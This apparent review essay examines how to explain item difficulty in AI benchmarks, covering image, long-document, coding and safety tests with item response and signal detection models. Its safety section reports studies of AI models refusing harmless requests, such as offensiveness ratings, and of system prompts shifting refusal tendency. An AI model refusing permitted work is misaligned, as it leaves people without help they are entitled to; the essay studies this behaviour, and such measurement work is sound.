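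The evidence of transfer is strongest for demand levels, because Zhou and colleagues tested them on whole benchmarks left out of training. Cui and colleagues found and tested their statements within one dataset at a time. The statement about calculations that use earlier results could apply to many mathematics tests, but the one about finding a position in an order would be of little use outside logic puzzles. One could test whether the GSM8K statements transfer by coding a different mathematics benchmark with them and predicting its difficulties with the GSM8K weights. Embeddings can be computed for any text, but word embeddings failed on new benchmarks. More modern embeddings, like those from Llama 3, might do better.

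The approaches also need different data. Finding statements and training the embedding predictor both require answers from many language models, which are easy to get for a popular public benchmark but hard for a new or expensive one. ADeLe requires results from only the model of interest, on items that already have ratings. An evaluator can then rate the new benchmark's items without running the model on them.

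None of these studies separates the difficulty that comes from the input from the difficulty that comes from the query. ADeLe's ratings and the embeddings both describe the item as a whole. The statements are easier to sort, and those for BBH-structured fall into different groups. The number of things to put in order is a feature of the input, and the plausibility of the options is a feature of the answers. Whether a position requires the whole order depends on both the input and the query, since a single clue may settle who finished first but not who finished fourth. The statement about requiring the whole order has a gap of 1.3, almost as large as the 1.4 for putting five or more things in order. Asking for several positions in each puzzle would show how much of that 1.3 remains when the input stays the same.

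## Does the input or the query make multimodal, long-document and coding tasks hard for models?

Many AI benchmarks use school mathematics problems and logic puzzles that mix the input and the query in a few sentences. The two are easier to tell apart when a model answers a question about an image, searches a long document or fixes a bug in a code repository. Researchers have studied difficulty in all three settings, but only the work on long documents comes close to the crossed design needed to separate the input's effect on difficulty from the query's.

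### Hiding the image or the text

In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) built the removal test into an item response model. They gave 24 AI models that accept images (23 for SEED-Bench) 900 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks: MMMU (university subjects), MathVista (mathematics with figures) and SEED-Bench (general image understanding). Each question came in four formats: complete, without its text, without its image, and without either, leaving only the instructions and answer options.

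Their simpler model, M2IRT, is a 2PL in which ability and difficulty change with the format. Below, "image" and "text" are 1 if the model can see that part and 0 if it can't:

ability = base ability + image × image ability + text × text ability + image × text × cross-modal ability

difficulty = base difficulty − image × image difficulty − text × text difficulty − image × text × cross-modal difficulty

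Discrimination is also a sum of four such parts. Suppose the museum notice is a photograph, and the question about it is text with four answer options. Let the base difficulty be 1.1, the image and text difficulties 0.1 each, and the cross-modal difficulty 1.5. An AI model has a base ability of 0, image and text abilities of 0.1 each, and a cross-modal ability of 0.8. With a discrimination of 1 throughout, its chances are:

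| Format | Ability | Difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Photograph and options | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Question and options | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Everything | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.83 |

The names of the difficulty components are misleading, because a high cross-modal difficulty makes the complete item easier. Cross-modal difficulty measures how much answering an item depends on seeing both modalities together. An item that nearly every AI model fails even with both visible would have a cross-modal difficulty close to zero.

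The fuller model, M3IRT, gives each kind of ability its own discrimination, so that success on an item can depend heavily on image ability and hardly at all on text ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(weighted sum of the four abilities − difficulty)))

The weights are the discriminations, and an ability counts only in formats that show the relevant parts. (The published formula subtracts the image, text and cross-modal abilities, which would make better models do worse. This is presumably a sign error.)

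The estimates make sense for individual examples. One MMMU item with a high cross-modal difficulty shows a graph of a duck's velocity and asks at what point the duck stopped moving forward. Answering requires both the graph and the question. An item with a low cross-modal difficulty shows cholera bacteria, and a reader can guess the question from the image and answer options alone.

M2IRT and M3IRT were also good at avoiding bad questions. Uebayashi and colleagues spoiled some questions by swapping their images or texts, mixed them with the originals, and used several methods to choose a tenth of the items for ranking AI models. On MMMU, the ranking from the M3IRT selection correlated at 0.89 with the ranking on the original benchmark, compared with 0.77 for a random selection and 0.50 for an ordinary item response model. Spoiled questions made up 9% of the M3IRT selection and 31% of the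 random selection. But splitting difficulty into parts didn't clearly improve predictions of held-out answers, with an AUC of about 0.8 either way.

The estimated abilities of individual AI models are less reliable. The fitting procedure kept every ability between zero and a fixed upper limit, and many estimates ended up at one of these bounds. On SEED-Bench, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL 72B have identical estimates for all four abilities. On MMMU, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B has the highest total estimated ability, well above Gemini 1.5 Pro. Uebayashi and colleagues infer that two Claude models rely mainly on text in MMMU, because their estimated text ability is at the upper limit and their estimated cross-modal ability is zero. Comparing those models' accuracy with and without the images would be a safer test.

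They also gave crowd workers 200 questions from each benchmark in three of the formats. The workers' gain from seeing both parts correlated with cross-modal difficulty at 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. The last two figures are weak evidence that people and AI models differ, because the workers correctly answered only 41% of the MMMU questions and 23% of the MathVista ones even with everything visible.

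### Image and text are different from input and query

The text of a multimodal question can contain part of the input as well as the query, so separating the image from the text doesn't separate the input from the query. One MMMU item describes an 82-year-old woman with a worsening cough. Its image is a table of her vital signs. Its text gives her smoking history and the result of a lung test, then asks which receptor the most suitable inhaled drug blocks. The smoking history and test result are part of the input, so hiding the text removes them along with the query, while hiding the image removes only the vital signs.

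A model that isn't given the query will fail whether the answer is the patient's heart rate, which it could read from the table, or the receptor, which requires medical knowledge to identify. So hiding the query text can't show how demanding the query is.

To test whether the input and the query add to difficulty independently, researchers could ask several queries about one image of a patient's vital signs, such as what her heart rate is and how far her oxygen level falls when she walks. They could then repeat the queries with the vital signs typed out. If typing them out made every query easier by the same amount, reading the image would add a fixed difficulty. If it helped only with the comparison of oxygen levels, the difficulty added by the image would depend on the query.

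### Longer documents and more scattered evidence

Long documents are easier to experiment on, because researchers can add text around the evidence without changing the question. *NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI models on 4,000 questions about excerpts from 83 novels. GPT-4o wrote a question about one paragraph. To make the questions harder, the researchers added related paragraphs from the same novel one at a time, and GPT-4o rewrote the question each time so that the answer required all of them. The table shows the models' average accuracy in percent.

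| Text supplied | 1 paragraph needed | 2 needed | 3 needed | 4 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the paragraphs needed | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| 64,000 tokens | 86.4 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 73.8 |
| 96,000 tokens | 83.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 68.9 |

The bottom three rows form a crossed table, so we can divide their variance as described earlier. The number of paragraphs accounts for 82% of the variance among these 12 averages, length for 18%, and the interaction for less than 1%. The shares differ this much mostly because of the ranges that Gupta and colleagues chose, since the number of paragraphs quadruples across the table while length only doubles. Doubling the length lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and so does going from two paragraphs to four.

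Needing more paragraphs lowered the models' scores much more when the input was long, which is visible only when the top row is included. When models saw only the paragraphs they needed, needing four instead of one lowered their scores by 1 point. In a 64,000-token excerpt, it lowered them by nearly 13 points. On the log-odds scale, the drops are about 0.2 and 0.8, so the models' high scores in the top row don't explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues then dropped every question that any of the seven models had missed in the top row, so all seven could answer the questions behind the other rows when given only the right paragraphs. The four-paragraph questions were hard because the models had to find and use four paragraphs among tens of thousands of words. The number of paragraphs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the query is by itself.

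These models are older (the strongest are o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and newer ones would probably lose less. The interaction also seems to weaken with length, since going from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowers scores by 4.6 points for one-paragraph questions and 4.9 for four-paragraph ones.

### When a longer document means more work

Some queries need the same number of passages however long the document is, while others require more work as it grows. Suppose a document contains one notice for each of 100 museums. Finding when one museum opens requires reading one notice, counting the museums that open on Mondays requires reading all 100, and listing every pair with the same opening hours requires checking 4,950 pairs. With 200 notices, the first query still requires one notice, but the count requires 200 and the list requires checking 19,900 pairs.

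In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested GPT-5 on three kinds of query, with inputs from about 8,000 to 1 million tokens. GPT-5 could read only 272,000 tokens at once. It did well at finding a single fact in long texts. As the inputs grew, its scores fell sooner and faster on queries that required it to use nearly every entry, and faster still on queries that required nearly every pair of entries.

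The single-fact task also used a different kind of text, so the best comparison is between the other two tasks, which both used lists of short questions that GPT-5 had to sort into categories. GPT-5 scored 44% on queries about all the entries with 131,000 tokens of input, but 0.1% on queries about pairs of entries with only 32,000 tokens. The more demanding query had a larger effect than the fourfold reduction in length. Part of the gap in scores may have other causes, because the pairs task has only 20 queries, uses a different scoring rule and requires long lists as answers.

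The result also depended on the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues kept the document outside GPT-5's context and let GPT-5 write programs that passed pieces of it to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. This raised the score from 44% to 56% on queries about all entries, and from 0.1% to 58% on queries about pairs. So queries about pairs in a long list were extremely hard only when GPT-5 read the whole list directly.

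### Measuring the demands of existing questions

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, looked for the same effects in 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They removed questions that a model could answer without the document, and measured three features besides length:

- evidence scope, the share of the document that contains evidence for the answer
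- evidence dispersion, the share of the remaining text that lies between the first piece of evidence and the last
- reasoning depth, the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before

Suppose a document of 10,000 tokens has two 50-token pieces of evidence, starting at tokens 2,000 and 7,000. Its scope is 100/10,000, or 1%. Of the 9,900 other tokens, 4,950 lie between the two pieces, so its dispersion is 0.5. The question about how much longer the museum is open on Saturday than on Monday has a depth of four: look up the opening and closing times, calculate each day's hours, subtract Monday's lunch hour, and compare the days. Looking up more of these times in parallel wouldn't add to the depth.

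Length is a feature of the input, but the other three depend on both the document and the question, as the number of facts does in the reading studies.

Qin and colleagues gave the questions to four AI models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and fitted a logistic regression that accounted for differences between models and between sources. The table compares questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each feature within their source. The last two columns show how a similar increase in document length changes the score when the other feature is low or high. All changes are in percentage points.

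| Feature | Change in score from low to high | Cost of length when feature is low | Cost of length when feature is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document length | −1.66 | | |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.13 | −2.01 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −1.16 | −1.82 |

Longer documents reduced performance more when the evidence was broad or dispersed. The interaction between length and depth could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues write that performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is dispersed, but the extra loss is only 0.9 points. The effects may look small partly because questions from the same source tend to be alike, so the 25th and 75th percentiles are often close together.

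The figure for length doesn't measure the effect of adding irrelevant text. Scope is a share of the document, so if a document doubles in length and its scope stays the same, the evidence has doubled too. Doubling the length with padding alone would halve the scope, and in the regression these two changes have opposite effects on the score. This problem affects the interaction between length and scope less, because Qin and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the share of evidence with the number of evidence tokens.

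Labeling errors have probably shrunk the figure for depth. Two language models labeled the chains of reasoning, and they agreed on depth for only 66% of questions, with a correlation of 0.48 between their depth labels.

The effects of broad evidence and dispersed evidence seemed to add up. Questions low on both scored 3.6 points above the average for their source, and questions high on both scored 2.9 points below it. Both results were close to what the regression predicted without an interaction between breadth and dispersion. Questions with both dispersed evidence and deep reasoning did worse than predicted, but 62% of them came from one source, SciTrek, which asks about collections of scientific articles. The effect of breadth also varied between AI models, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash, broader evidence went with slightly higher scores.

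Because these results are correlations, Qin and colleagues suggest keeping the evidence and reasoning the same while changing the surrounding text. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) describes a benchmark in which researchers can set the reasoning difficulty and the length separately. It also warns that software can easily detect and filter out the padding in many older tests. Padding that resembles the evidence, such as notices from other museums, would better test whether input length matters.

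### Predicting which coding tasks agents will fail

In a typical coding benchmark, an agent receives a code repository and a description of a bug, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests on the patched program. The repository is the input and the description is the query. The tests and the reference solution are on the answer side.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicted difficulty from all four sources. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, which both consist of repository issues; GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster; and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the task statement, tests and solution on scales such as how much specialized knowledge the task needs. An agent running GPT-5.4 explored each repository and rated features such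 as its size and how many files the solution would probably affect.

Ge and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty from agents' results, then predicted it with a penalized linear regression on 15 of these ratings. The table shows the AUC for predicting whether an agent would succeed on tasks left out of training.

| Features used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
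|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only each agent's average success | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Statement and repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Statement, repository and tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| All four sources | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| All except the repository | 0.840 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.797 |
| All except the tests | 0.837 | 0.735 | 0.766 | 0.798 |
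| Difficulty measured from the answers | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The most useful source differs between benchmarks. Leaving out the solution hurts prediction most on GSO, where the AUC falls from 0.774 to 0.728, perhaps because the solution shows how clever an optimization the task needs. The repository matters most on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, predicting from the statement alone works almost as well as using all the sources, which may be partly because Claude's prompt for those tasks included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard.

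The predictions are less accurate for a benchmark left out of the regression's training data. With the ratings, the AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.743 and 0.778 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark. An item response model given the answers reached 0.913 and 0.912. Embeddings of the statement and solution did worse than the ratings on both held-out benchmarks, and adding them to the ratings lowered the AUC. In ADeLe, readable ratings also worked better on new benchmarks than embeddings did.

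### Separating the model from its scaffold

To combine results from several benchmarks, Ge and colleagues also divided each agent's ability into two parts:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)))

Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, which makes it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale. On this scale, the average difficulty is −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33. The scaffold ForgeCode adds 0.77 to this, while Claude Code subtracts 0.71. On a GSO task of average difficulty, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 0.77 chance of success with ForgeCode and 0.43 with Claude Code.

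The formula predicted the results of new pairings well when the model and the scaffold had each appeared in other pairings. The AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to the 0.949 and 0.935 of a predictor fitted with access to the answers. However, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once, so their abilities are hard to separate from those of the models they ran with.

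The good predictions are also only weak evidence that the two abilities add up, because on SWE-bench Verified, using just the larger or just the smaller ability gave an AUC of 0.937, almost the same as the 0.939 for their sum. If the abilities do add up, a better scaffold should raise the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the long-document results, where one scaffold raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on one kind of query and 58 points on another. Coding tasks may vary less in how much they depend on the scaffold.

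### Why a change in AUC is not a share of difficulty

The four sources of information about SWE-bench Verified tasks overlap, so the AUCs don't establish that the statement accounts for most of the difficulty or that the repository accounts for little. Adding the other three sources to the statement raises the AUC by 0.059. Removing just one of them from the full set lowers it by 0.005 for the repository, 0.008 for the tests and 0.012 for the solution, which add up to only 0.025, because the remaining sources supply much of the same information. The repository also adds 0.011 if it comes right after the statement, but 0.005 if it comes last.

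*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) reports both AUC and R². One agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, attempted each of 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories several times. Programs computed all 54 features used for prediction, so anyone can reproduce them exactly. The patch features describe the reference solution, such as how many lines it deletes. The repository features include the number of files and folders, and the prompt features are mostly counts of grammatical structures that can make a sentence complex or ambiguous. In the table, AUC measures how well the features predict whether any attempt succeeded, and R² measures how well they predict the share of attempts that succeeded, both on held-out tasks.

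| Features | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.599 | 0.025 |
| Repository | 0.839 | 0.350 |
| Patch | 0.846 | 0.375 |
| Patch and repository | 0.861 | 0.401 |
| All | 0.863 | 0.406 |

AUC isn't proportional to explained variance. The gain in AUC over 0.5 is about 3.5 times as large for the patch features as for the prompt features, but the R² is 15 times as large.

Even R² doesn't show how much the patch and the repository each contribute. Adding patch features to repository features raises R² by 0.051, and adding repository features to patch features raises it by 0.026. The remaining 0.324, or 81% of their combined R², could be credited to either.

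Some of this overlap may come from recognizing a task's source, as with reading items that share a passage. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so most repositories probably have tasks in both the training and test sets. The tasks also came from two collections, and features of the patch or repository might reveal which one. A linear regression can't pick out single repositories as easily, which could help explain why its R² was only 0.17. Real interactions between features could also explain the low R². Holding out whole repositories and analyzing the two collections separately would help show which explanation is right.

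The query may matter more than the low figure for the prompt suggests, because counting pronouns doesn't reveal what a bug report asks for. In Ge and colleagues' study, ratings by Claude that took the statement's meaning into account raised the AUC on SWE-bench Verified from 0.718 to 0.786. Al-Haque and Johnson found that prompt features were among the five most influential for 70% of tasks with a predicted chance of success near the average, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks. But a task is more likely to land near the average if its patch and repository features have small effects, which leaves more room for prompt features to rank highly.

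The labels that assign each source of difficulty to the input or the query are also imprecise. The agent that rated repositories had read the bug report, so its estimate of how many files the solution would affect depends on both the input and the query. The size of the reference patch also depends on both, through the organization of the existing code and the change requested in the report. Patch size may also be a proxy for the time a person would need, which *BRIDGE* found to predict difficulty well.

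### Crossing bug reports with repositories

Ge and colleagues suggest building tasks that differ in only one respect to find what makes them difficult. A crossed experiment could test the repository and the bug report together in this way.

Researchers could take 20 repositories and plant the same four bugs in two versions of each, the full repository and a smaller one without the modules unrelated to the bugs. Two of the bugs would need a change in one place, and two would need changes in three files. Each bug would have two reports, one naming the faulty function and one describing only what the user sees, for a total of 320 tasks.

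All four bugs would be in the code at once, so the eight reports for one version of a repository would be different queries about the same input. Differences in difficulty between them would come from the query, or from how it relates to the code. Comparing the same report across the two versions would show how much difficulty the extra code adds. If the extra code made the vague reports harder but not the precise ones, repository size would matter mainly because the agent has to search for the bug.

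Such an experiment would be affordable. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running an agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so 320 tasks of similar size would cost about $220 to $320 per agent.

Measuring the effect of the tests would take even less work. If the agents can't see the tests, researchers can grade the same patches twice, first with the original tests and then with a second set that checks only what the bug report asks for. Any patch that fails the original tests but passes the second set failed because of a requirement that was in neither the repository nor the report.

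## Can the difficulty of safety test items be explained in the same way?

A safety test may give a model credit for refusing a dangerous request, answering a harmless one, or telling the truth about something people often get wrong. Item response models still work if responses that get credit are scored 1 and all others 0. An item is then hard if few models get credit on it. But a model can fail such an item without lacking any skill, which makes the item's difficulty harder to explain.

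### Skill and willingness to refuse

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests, even if it couldn't tell them from harmless ones. The score therefore measures a tendency to refuse at least as much as the skill of recognizing harm. On some safety tests, knowing more lowers a model's score. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) includes a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and it counts correct answers as unsafe, so the "hard" questions are the ones most models answer correctly.

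Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the skill from the tendency if the test includes both unsafe and safe requests:

discriminability = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of safe requests refused)

criterion = −½ × (z(share of unsafe requests refused) + z(share of safe requests refused))

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Higher discriminability means that a model better separates the requests it should refuse from those it should answer, and a lower criterion means that it refuses more of both.

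In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Some prompts stressed answering directly and others stressed refusing. The prompt affected the criterion much more than it affected discriminability. The criterion averaged 0.55 with the answering prompts and 0.30 with the refusing ones, and all 13 models shifted in this direction.

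If discriminability stayed at 2.46, its average under the answering prompts, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 75% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 6%. A benchmark with only unsafe requests would show an improvement, even though the model would be no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The models also differed widely in discriminability, so skill still matters. The estimates for the three strongest models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are rough because each received only about 30 requests.

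### Why a single scale would mislead

The largest study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, covers 192 models and 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. It fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave each model up to eight abilities. It then used factor analysis to find how many underlying tendencies could account for the correlations between those abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

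They called the first factor refusal strictness. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness.

The third factor, contextual harm, is less certain. It is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by matching them against set phrases, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. The researchers are confident only that there are at least two factors.

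If a developer makes a model stricter, harmful requests become easier for it and OR-Bench-Hard items become harder. A single ability can describe both changes only if some items have negative discriminations, meaning that a higher ability makes success less likely. That ability scale would measure strictness, and a stricter model isn't always safer. Averaging the benchmarks doesn't solve the problem either, because a gain on one kind of item hides a loss on the other.

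Even one benchmark may need several scales. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 81 AI models' results on 398 HarmBench items, including direct requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A statistical model that gave each AI model a separate ability for each group of items predicted held-out results better than the best statistical model with only one ability. The typical probability assigned to the actual result was 0.77 with separate abilities and 0.72 with one.

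The copyright items stood out most. Ability on them correlated at only 0.45 with ability on direct requests, compared with 0.79 between direct and contextual requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on having memorized it. If so, the feature "asks for copyrighted text" changes which ability an item measures as well as adding to its difficulty.

Separating the groups also affected comparisons between developers. When the researchers matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a single overall ability, 13 items still seemed to favor one developer. When they matched the models on ability within each group of items, only one did.

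One scale may be enough to explain difficulty in a narrower set of items. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that a single factor dominated the results on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. But MultiJail was designed to contain only harmful requests, so it couldn't reveal the conflict with over-refusal. On a second dataset, the evidence for a single factor was borderline.

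*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that interactions between models and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the variance in measured safety. A model's standing therefore depended heavily on the benchmark, though this analysis included only five models.

### Shorter tests without explanations

So far, researchers have mainly used the difficulty of safety items to shorten tests. An adaptive test estimates a model's ability after each answer, then picks the item that would provide the most information at that ability:

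information = discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

For a model of ability 0, an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2 provides 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information. Lowering the discrimination to 1 would reduce this to 0.25. Raising the difficulty to 2 instead would reduce it to about 0.07, because the model would almost certainly fail the item.

Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six safety benchmarks, and the number of items it saved varied widely. On AIR-Bench 2024, rankings of held-out models based on six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 had a correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark's rankings, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, 17 random items did as well as 17 adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random selection was better in large samples. At about 3,000 items, its correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.82 for adaptive selection.

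They also found that item response models can distinguish between AI models with nearly perfect scores. On one benchmark of 1,000 items, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 corresponded to ability estimates almost five units apart. However, the model that scored 0.999 failed only one item, so its ability estimate, and therefore the size of the gap, depends heavily on that item.

An adaptive test can use an item's difficulty even if no one knows why the item is hard, but many AI models must first answer the item to measure that difficulty. A predictive model could instead provisionally estimate a new item's difficulty from its features, as Duolingo's does for its English test.

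### The closest work to a feature model

No published study appears to have fitted an LLTM, or a similar item response model, that predicts the difficulty of safety items from features of their content. The study of MultiJail comes closest. All 315 prompts appear in all ten languages, so Zhang and colleagues could divide difficulty in a crossed design:

difficulty = prompt hardness + language effect + prompt-language gap

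Including the interaction between prompt and language raised the AUC for held-out responses from 0.888 to 0.940. Predicting from each language's average alone gave an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. So language mattered mainly through its effect on particular prompts.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in the gaps, although a few bad translations, such as "warm a car" for "hot-wire a car", produced large gaps. Prompts about theft and weapons tended to have larger gaps than those about abstract subjects such as discrimination. But each prompt's hardness is still estimated separately, with no explanation of what causes it. Also, the 61 test-takers were only 16 models run at various sampling settings.

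*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) does use features, though in a logistic regression rather than an item response model. It studies unnecessary refusals by 16 models on three harmless tasks. The models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, 5.6% of requests to rate its politeness, and 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. In the regression, changing the task from judging sentences to rating offensiveness added 4.16 to the log-odds of refusal. Rewording the request had much less effect.

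Each task used different texts, so the effect of the task may come from the input as well as the query. Asking for both offensiveness and politeness ratings of the same texts would separate the effects of query and input. These weights are also unlikely to hold for newer models. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness items, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%.

### Dividing a safety item into input and query

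Suppose a user supplies an email thread (the input) and asks when a colleague leaves work (the query). The model should answer if the thread is about sharing a lift home, but refuse if the colleague has asked the user to stay away. A request to summarize the thread is harmless in both cases, so the harm comes from the combination of input and query.

This creates a problem that ordinary tests don't have. Changing the thread changes which response earns credit, so the same tendency to refuse can help on one version and hurt on the other. It would be better to predict refusal itself and decide afterwards whether refusal was right. With invented weights:

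log-odds of refusal = strictness + 1 × worrying thread + 1 × asks for leaving time + 4 × both

| Thread | Query | Right response | Chance of refusal, strictness −4 | Chance of refusal, strictness −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift home | Summarize | Answer | 2% | 8% |
| Lift home | Leaving time | Answer | 5% | 18% |
| Asked to stay away | Summarize | Answer | 5% | 18% |
| Asked to stay away | Leaving time | Refuse | 88% | 97% |

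The interaction weight of 4 shows that the model considers the thread and the query together. The two weights of 1 show that it also reacts to each separately, which causes unnecessary refusals. Raising strictness increases refusals in every row. Estimating these weights for each AI model would show whether a better score came from better judgment or from more refusals.

Researchers could add the subject of the request, the amount of context, and how explicit the harmful purpose is. Explicitness is similar to whether the passage in a reading test states the answer or leaves the reader to infer it. In the email example, the colleague might have plainly asked the user to stay away, or the thread might only imply that the colleague wants this.

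Some existing datasets have parts of the necessary design. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) crosses ten subjects with five levels of harm, which would help separate their effects, and gives two paraphrases of each request. However, all the requests at the highest harm level come from AdvBench, so they may also differ in style or be more familiar to models. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses paraphrases with the same intent to find out when wording alone changes a model's decision.

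*SoSBench* (2025) is a set of safety prompts about science, and GPT-4.1 rated how hard each prompt is to understand and to answer. These ratings are close to the division between input and query, but a question that is hard to answer can be easy to refuse. Readability is easier to measure, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) includes it in a study of 26 small models. Readability would not capture the difference between the two email threads, which could be equally easy to read.

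### When too much and too little are both wrong

In the models discussed so far, more ability always raises the chance of success, or always lowers it if the discrimination is negative. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a different formula for propensities, which are tendencies such as risk aversion. Each item has a band of suitable values with a lower and an upper limit:

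P = scale × 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (propensity − lower limit))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (upper limit − propensity)))

The scale makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the slope is steeper for narrower bands. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the suitable level of caution runs from −1 to 3. A careless answer might leave out a warning, while an overcautious model might refuse to answer. With the paper's adjustments and a basic slope of 1, the chances are:

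| Caution | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good response | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

If an item has no upper limit, the formula becomes an ordinary 2PL. This suggests a way to put harmful and harmless requests on one scale of caution. A clearly harmful request would have only a lower limit, and a clearly harmless one only an upper limit. Difficulty would no longer be a single number, since an item could be hard because the band between its limits is narrow or because most models lie to one side of it.

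Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They didn't test refusals of harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated each item's band using written rubrics, much as GPT-4o rated demand levels for ADeLe. The researchers then used system prompts to push 12 models towards either extreme of each propensity, and the measured propensities usually moved as intended.

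Adding the propensity ratings to ADeLe's demand levels improved predictions only slightly. On 360 questions, half unanswerable from the text supplied, the average AUC rose by about 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, it rose by 0.019 when the researchers held out a whole benchmark, and hardly at all when they held out items at random. Propensities might matter more in safety tests, where a lack of skill causes fewer of the failures, but someone would need to write and test rubrics for caution.

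### Errors by automated judges

An item can also look hard because of how the benchmark scores it. The judge, usually another language model, decides whether each response is harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same HarmBench responses from six models.

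The share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording of the grading instructions, a difference of about 1.4 units on the log-odds scale for the same responses. For copyright requests, the share graded harmful across the six models varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 or less for every other category. A feature model might therefore estimate that copyright requests are unusually hard under one set of instructions but not under another. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions were most accurate.

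A judge that is equally strict about everything makes all items look harder but leaves their order much the same. Disagreements between judges about particular responses are worse for a feature model, because they change which items look hard. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that overall differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in ratings on the safety benchmark AILuminate, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%.

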